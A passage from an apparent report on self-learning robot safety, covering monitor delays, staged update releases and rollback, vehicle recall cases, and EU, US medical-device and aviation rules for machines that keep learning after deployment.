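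A slow monitor has the same effect. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that a safety check that takes too long to compute can reach the right decision too late to matter. In the table, increasing the check time from a tenth of a second to half a second more than doubles the distance at the lower speed. Alarms for failed tasks can also come too late. In the RESCUE simulations, they sounded, on average, long after the last good moment to recover.

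The backup has its own weaknesses. Braking is a safe response for a wheeled robot, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-step may fall on someone. A monitor that uses the same faulty sensor as the policy will miss the same hazard. If worn brakes halve the deceleration, the distance in the first row grows from 0.35 m to 0.6 m. Engineers therefore need to test the backup again whenever the robot's speed, load or hardware changes, even if the backup's code hasn't changed.

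### Releasing to a few robots first

Suppose the faster restocking policy passes its tests, but the tests missed a fault that raises incidents from 1 to 10 per 1,000 episodes. The CUSUM monitor described earlier would need about 820 episodes to detect this. Assume that each robot completes 12 episodes an hour, and that engineers need two hours after the alarm to investigate and restore the old version:

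| Robots with the update | Time until the alarm | Incidents by then | Further incidents before rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 hours | 8 | 1 |
| 24 | 2.8 hours | 8 | 6 |
| 96 | 43 minutes | 8 | 23 |

The number of incidents before the alarm is the same in every row because the monitor needs the same amount of evidence however many robots supply it. A limited release prevents the harm that builds up while people react. It helps most when reports arrive late, rollback is slow, or a single serious incident is enough to stop the release.

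The first robots to receive the update should include some at busy sites and some with older hardware, since a fault may appear only under those conditions. Engineers also need to reset the failure detectors' thresholds for the new version. After a first day without incidents on six robots, or 1,728 episodes, the company could conclude only that the incident rate is below about 1.7 per 1,000 episodes. It could then move to 24 robots, and another day without incidents would lower that limit to about 0.35 per 1,000 over the two days combined.

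The company should decide in advance which events would end the release, such as any injury or a CUSUM alarm, and who can order a rollback at night. Each robot should store the previous version so that it can return to it without a network connection.

### Withdrawing an update

Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, in October 2021, about a day after releasing it. The update could cause false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking. In its recall report to the US road-safety regulator, Tesla traced the fault to a break in communication between two chips in the car's computer that could produce wrong speed estimates for nearby vehicles. The company put cars back on version 10.2 and began sending out a corrected version on 25 October. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no resulting crashes or injuries.

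This limited release went only to drivers in a test programme, which kept the fault away from most of Tesla's customers. But those drivers used the update on public roads, among people who had not agreed to take part in the test. The fault was also partly in a safety function and could make a car brake hard for no reason, which can cause a collision from behind.

A more recent case shows that a fault may not appear at once. In October 2025, Stellantis stopped an over-the-air update for hybrid Jeep Wranglers after owners reported that their cars lost power, sometimes while driving. Checking that a car started normally after installation would not have revealed the fault. A robot fleet that receives new weights over a network could fail in the same ways, although neither company's vehicles were learning on the road.

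Rollback is more complicated for a robot that learns, because several parts of it may have changed. If an update altered the weights, control parameters, memory and written rules, there are 16 ways to combine the old and new parts, and engineers have tested only two. Restoring the old weights but keeping the new memory would produce an untested combination.

The recordings made by a withdrawn version also remain after it is withdrawn. The 16-robot fleet of Wang and colleagues takes about half its training examples from a shared store, so the next candidate could learn an unsafe shortcut from these recordings. Engineers can keep them out of training if each recording is labelled with the number of the version that produced it. The scenes in which the update failed should be added to the probe set.

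In their survey of self-improving robots, Luo and colleagues point out that rolling back a robot's software does not repair an object the robot has damaged. It also doesn't heal an injured customer or reverse the wear from a week of faster work. Shop staff who have got used to the new version's routes may step into the path of a robot running the old one. Engineers should therefore test the old version again before relying on it, with the robots and the shop in their present condition.

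## What law and safety standards require

The law can require someone other than the engineers to approve an update before release. Product-safety law relies heavily on checking a machine before sale, but a robot that keeps learning can soon differ from the version that passed. Regulators can require a new approval for each important change, or approve a range of changes in advance and require the manufacturer to stay within it.

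### Self-evolving machines in EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace the current machinery directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, must check any system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". The European Union explains in the regulation's introductory text that such systems might make harm considerably more likely and more severe because they depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected.

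A safety function protects people from a risk that could grow if the function failed. A network that detects people and stops the robot performs a safety function, but a policy that restocks shelves may not if a separate scanner protects people. The notified body assesses only the system with the safety function, so retraining the policy to work faster may need no outside assessment, even though a faster robot takes longer to stop and hits harder.

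The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) argues that the term covers any system produced by machine learning, whether or not it keeps learning after deployment. But the regulation's introductory text exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", which might describe a trained network that stays frozen in service. A manufacturer that sends robots a new frozen network every night could also argue that the robots don't evolve by themselves, though that argument would fail under Cristal Standards' reading.

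### Limits and records

Neither a machine of any kind nor its operators may change its control system's settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The control system's parameters must also not change uncontrollably where that could create a hazard, which would rule out a gain that drifts towards instability. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover any intended change in behaviour that the manufacturer can foresee when it sells the machine.

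Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must meet three further requirements:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- The machine must be able to record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

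The limit on movement space can keep an arm out of an aisle, but it doesn't restrict speed or force within the permitted space. An arm that learned to follow the same path 50% faster would not breach this limit unless the manufacturer had included a maximum speed in the task definition. The general ban on hazardous changes would still apply, but someone would have to show that the extra speed was hazardous.

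The regulation also requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, covering five years from each upload. Both this log and the decision records exist only to prove compliance when an authority asks for them, and nobody has to search them for trends. If incidents rose slowly over 18 months, the earliest decision records could be gone before anyone investigated.

### When a change needs new approval

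A person who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to have its compliance assessed again. A digital change can qualify, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes certain physical or protective measures necessary, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety control system.

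Planned retraining isn't a substantial modification, even if an update makes the robot more dangerous. An unplanned update may also fall outside the definition if engineers can remove the danger by rolling back the update, because the robot then needs no new guard. The manufacturer would still have to correct a robot that no longer met the safety requirements.

The rules are stricter for a design certified through *type-examination*, in which a notified body checks the technical documents and a representative machine. The manufacturer must report every modification that may affect compliance, and each one needs additional approval, even if it was planned. The certificate lasts at most five years.

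### The AI Act and its revised dates

The EU's AI Act, a separate law passed in 2024, deals with continued learning more directly. Three of its articles on high-risk systems matter here:

- **Article 15** covers *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Developers of systems that keep learning must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible.
- **Article 43** requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes to a learning system that the provider fixed in advance and described in the documents for the first assessment.
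- **Article 72** requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to check that it still complies.

A robot could create a feedback loop by labelling its own training data. For example, if its detector often misses people in dark clothing, the robot will fail to record some close passes to them as near misses, and that night it will train on data that labels those passes as safe.

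However, these articles will not apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and removed machinery from most of the AI Act. The European Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also postponed the main high-risk rules for other systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Medical devices remain under the Act, so the three articles could still apply directly to a surgical robot.

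The Commission has to carry over the substance of Articles 15 and 72, along with rules on quality management, logs and incident reports, but not Article 43. The Machinery Regulation already excludes planned changes from its definition of substantial modification, but its rules on type-examination contain no such exemption. It is therefore unclear whether a notified body could approve a year of nightly changes to a safety system at once.

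EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. It adds that the effect of the move will depend on what the Commission writes, and that harmonised standards for AI in machinery are not yet available. Manufacturers normally use such standards to show that they comply.

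The Machinery Regulation will therefore limit what learning robots may do from January 2027, but for up to 18 months there will be no monitoring duty as broad as Article 72. During that time, manufacturers will have to test samples of their products and investigate the results only if they think the risks justify it. Article 72 may also miss some robots, since it will cover only high-risk AI. AI in a product generally counts as high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment, so a restocking policy that doesn't need the assessment may be exempt from the monitoring too.

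### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, describes the three parts of a *predetermined change control plan*:

- a description of each planned modification
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with criteria that it has to meet
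- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification and of all of them together

A change that follows the plan and meets its criteria needs no new submission to the FDA. If it misses a criterion, the manufacturer can't rely on the plan and has to work out whether the change needs a separate submission. Plans are optional, and a manufacturer can instead submit each significant change separately. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) keeps the same three parts.

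The guidance permits continuous learning only if the changes are planned. According to the National Law Review, the final version, issued in December 2024, covers changes that software makes automatically, "also known as 'continuous learning'". Sidley's *New U.S. FDA Draft Guidance Outlines Path To Faster Modification* (2023) reports that the earlier draft recommended a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer could verify, each marked as automatic or manual. A device might therefore retrain itself on a hospital's data if its plan specified the retraining, the test and the pass mark, but it could not learn any new behaviour simply because it raised its reward.

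Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the FDA requires the new device to be compared with the version authorised before those changes. This prevents a series of planned updates from gradually lowering the standard for the next device.

### Aircraft and road vehicles

Aviation regulators have been more cautious about learning in operation. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its guidance on machine learning to models that are frozen before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year distinguished "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. Neither document gave a complete process for approving an aircraft that learns in flight.

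The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include one on feedback loops, but the Omnibus neither permits nor forbids learning in flight.

Under UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles, developers must build a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. They must keep measuring indicators that could prove the argument wrong, and revise the argument when the vehicle changes. Developers choose the indicators and their limits. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

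### A warehouse robot retrained every night

Suppose a manufacturer sells a mobile robot to a warehouse in the EU in March 2027 and retrains it every night on the day's recordings. In one design, retraining changes only the policy that moves stock, and a scanner with fixed software stops the robot when someone comes close. In the other, it also changes the network that detects people. The table assumes that the notified body certifies this network by type-examination:

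| Duty | Only the stock-moving policy changes | The person detector changes too |
|---|---|---|
| Test before sale | Manufacturer assesses the risks, including those of planned retraining | Notified body also assesses the detector |
| Record | Safety decisions for one year, safety software versions for five | The same, with a new detector version each night |
| Report | Manufacturer alerts authorities if the robot breaks the rules and poses a risk | Manufacturer also tells the notified body of changes that may affect compliance |
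| Reapprove | No outside approval for planned updates that keep the robot compliant | Notified body approves each change that may affect compliance |

Almost all these duties fall on the manufacturer. The warehouse doesn't take them on by allowing the planned retraining. But if its own engineers taught the robot to lift loads over people's heads, and this required new guards connected to the safety controls, the warehouse would legally become the manufacturer.

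The second design could produce more than 1,800 versions of the detector during a five-year certificate. If each needed approval, retraining the detector every night would be impractical. The manufacturer could instead update the detector only a few times a year, while still retraining the stock-moving policy every night. The regulation also allows the manufacturer to ask a notified body to assess its whole quality system instead of one design. That might suit frequent updates better, but it is unclear how notified bodies will treat a safety system that changes every night.

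Even where the manufacturer may approve its own updates, one night is too short for a demanding test. In eight hours, 16 test robots could complete 1,536 five-minute trials, but this would leave no time for training. If no incidents occurred, the manufacturer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the incident rate was below about 2 per 1,000 trials. It would need to rely on limits that retraining can't alter, such as a maximum speed, and on monitoring in service.

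A robot that lawfully entered the market before 20 January 2027 can stay there under the old directive. It probably won't have to meet the new requirements just because it keeps learning, unless someone substantially modifies it.

In the United States, the FDA's plans would not apply to a warehouse robot, because it isn't a medical device. Federal workplace law gives employers a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, but it doesn't require a regulator to approve the robot before sale or after an update.

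### Monitoring without a threshold

Article 72 requires providers to monitor performance but sets no limit on how far it may fall. The Machinery Regulation refers to "increasing an existing risk" without giving an amount or a unit of exposure. Neither law specifies an acceptable detection delay or false alarm rate, so a manufacturer could not use either to judge whether a monitoring method detects problems soon enough. For example, with the CUSUM settings described earlier, a rise from 1 to 1.5 incidents per 1,000 episodes would take about 106,000 episodes to detect.

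Neither law specifies which version engineers should compare an update with. A manufacturer could compare each night's version only with the previous one, and small permitted increases in risk could add up unnoticed.

Incident reports will not fill this gap. The AI Act's reporting rules, which the Commission has to reflect in the Machinery Regulation, cover serious incidents such as deaths and serious injuries. Near misses could double without a manufacturer having to report them under those rules.

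The FDA's approach is more specific, because a manufacturer must propose acceptance criteria in advance for the agency to review. But the criteria differ from device to device, and a plan can still omit a harm that nobody foresaw. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans under the AI Act, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template could include fields for a reference version, a measure of harm and an alarm level, but the Omnibus doesn't require them.
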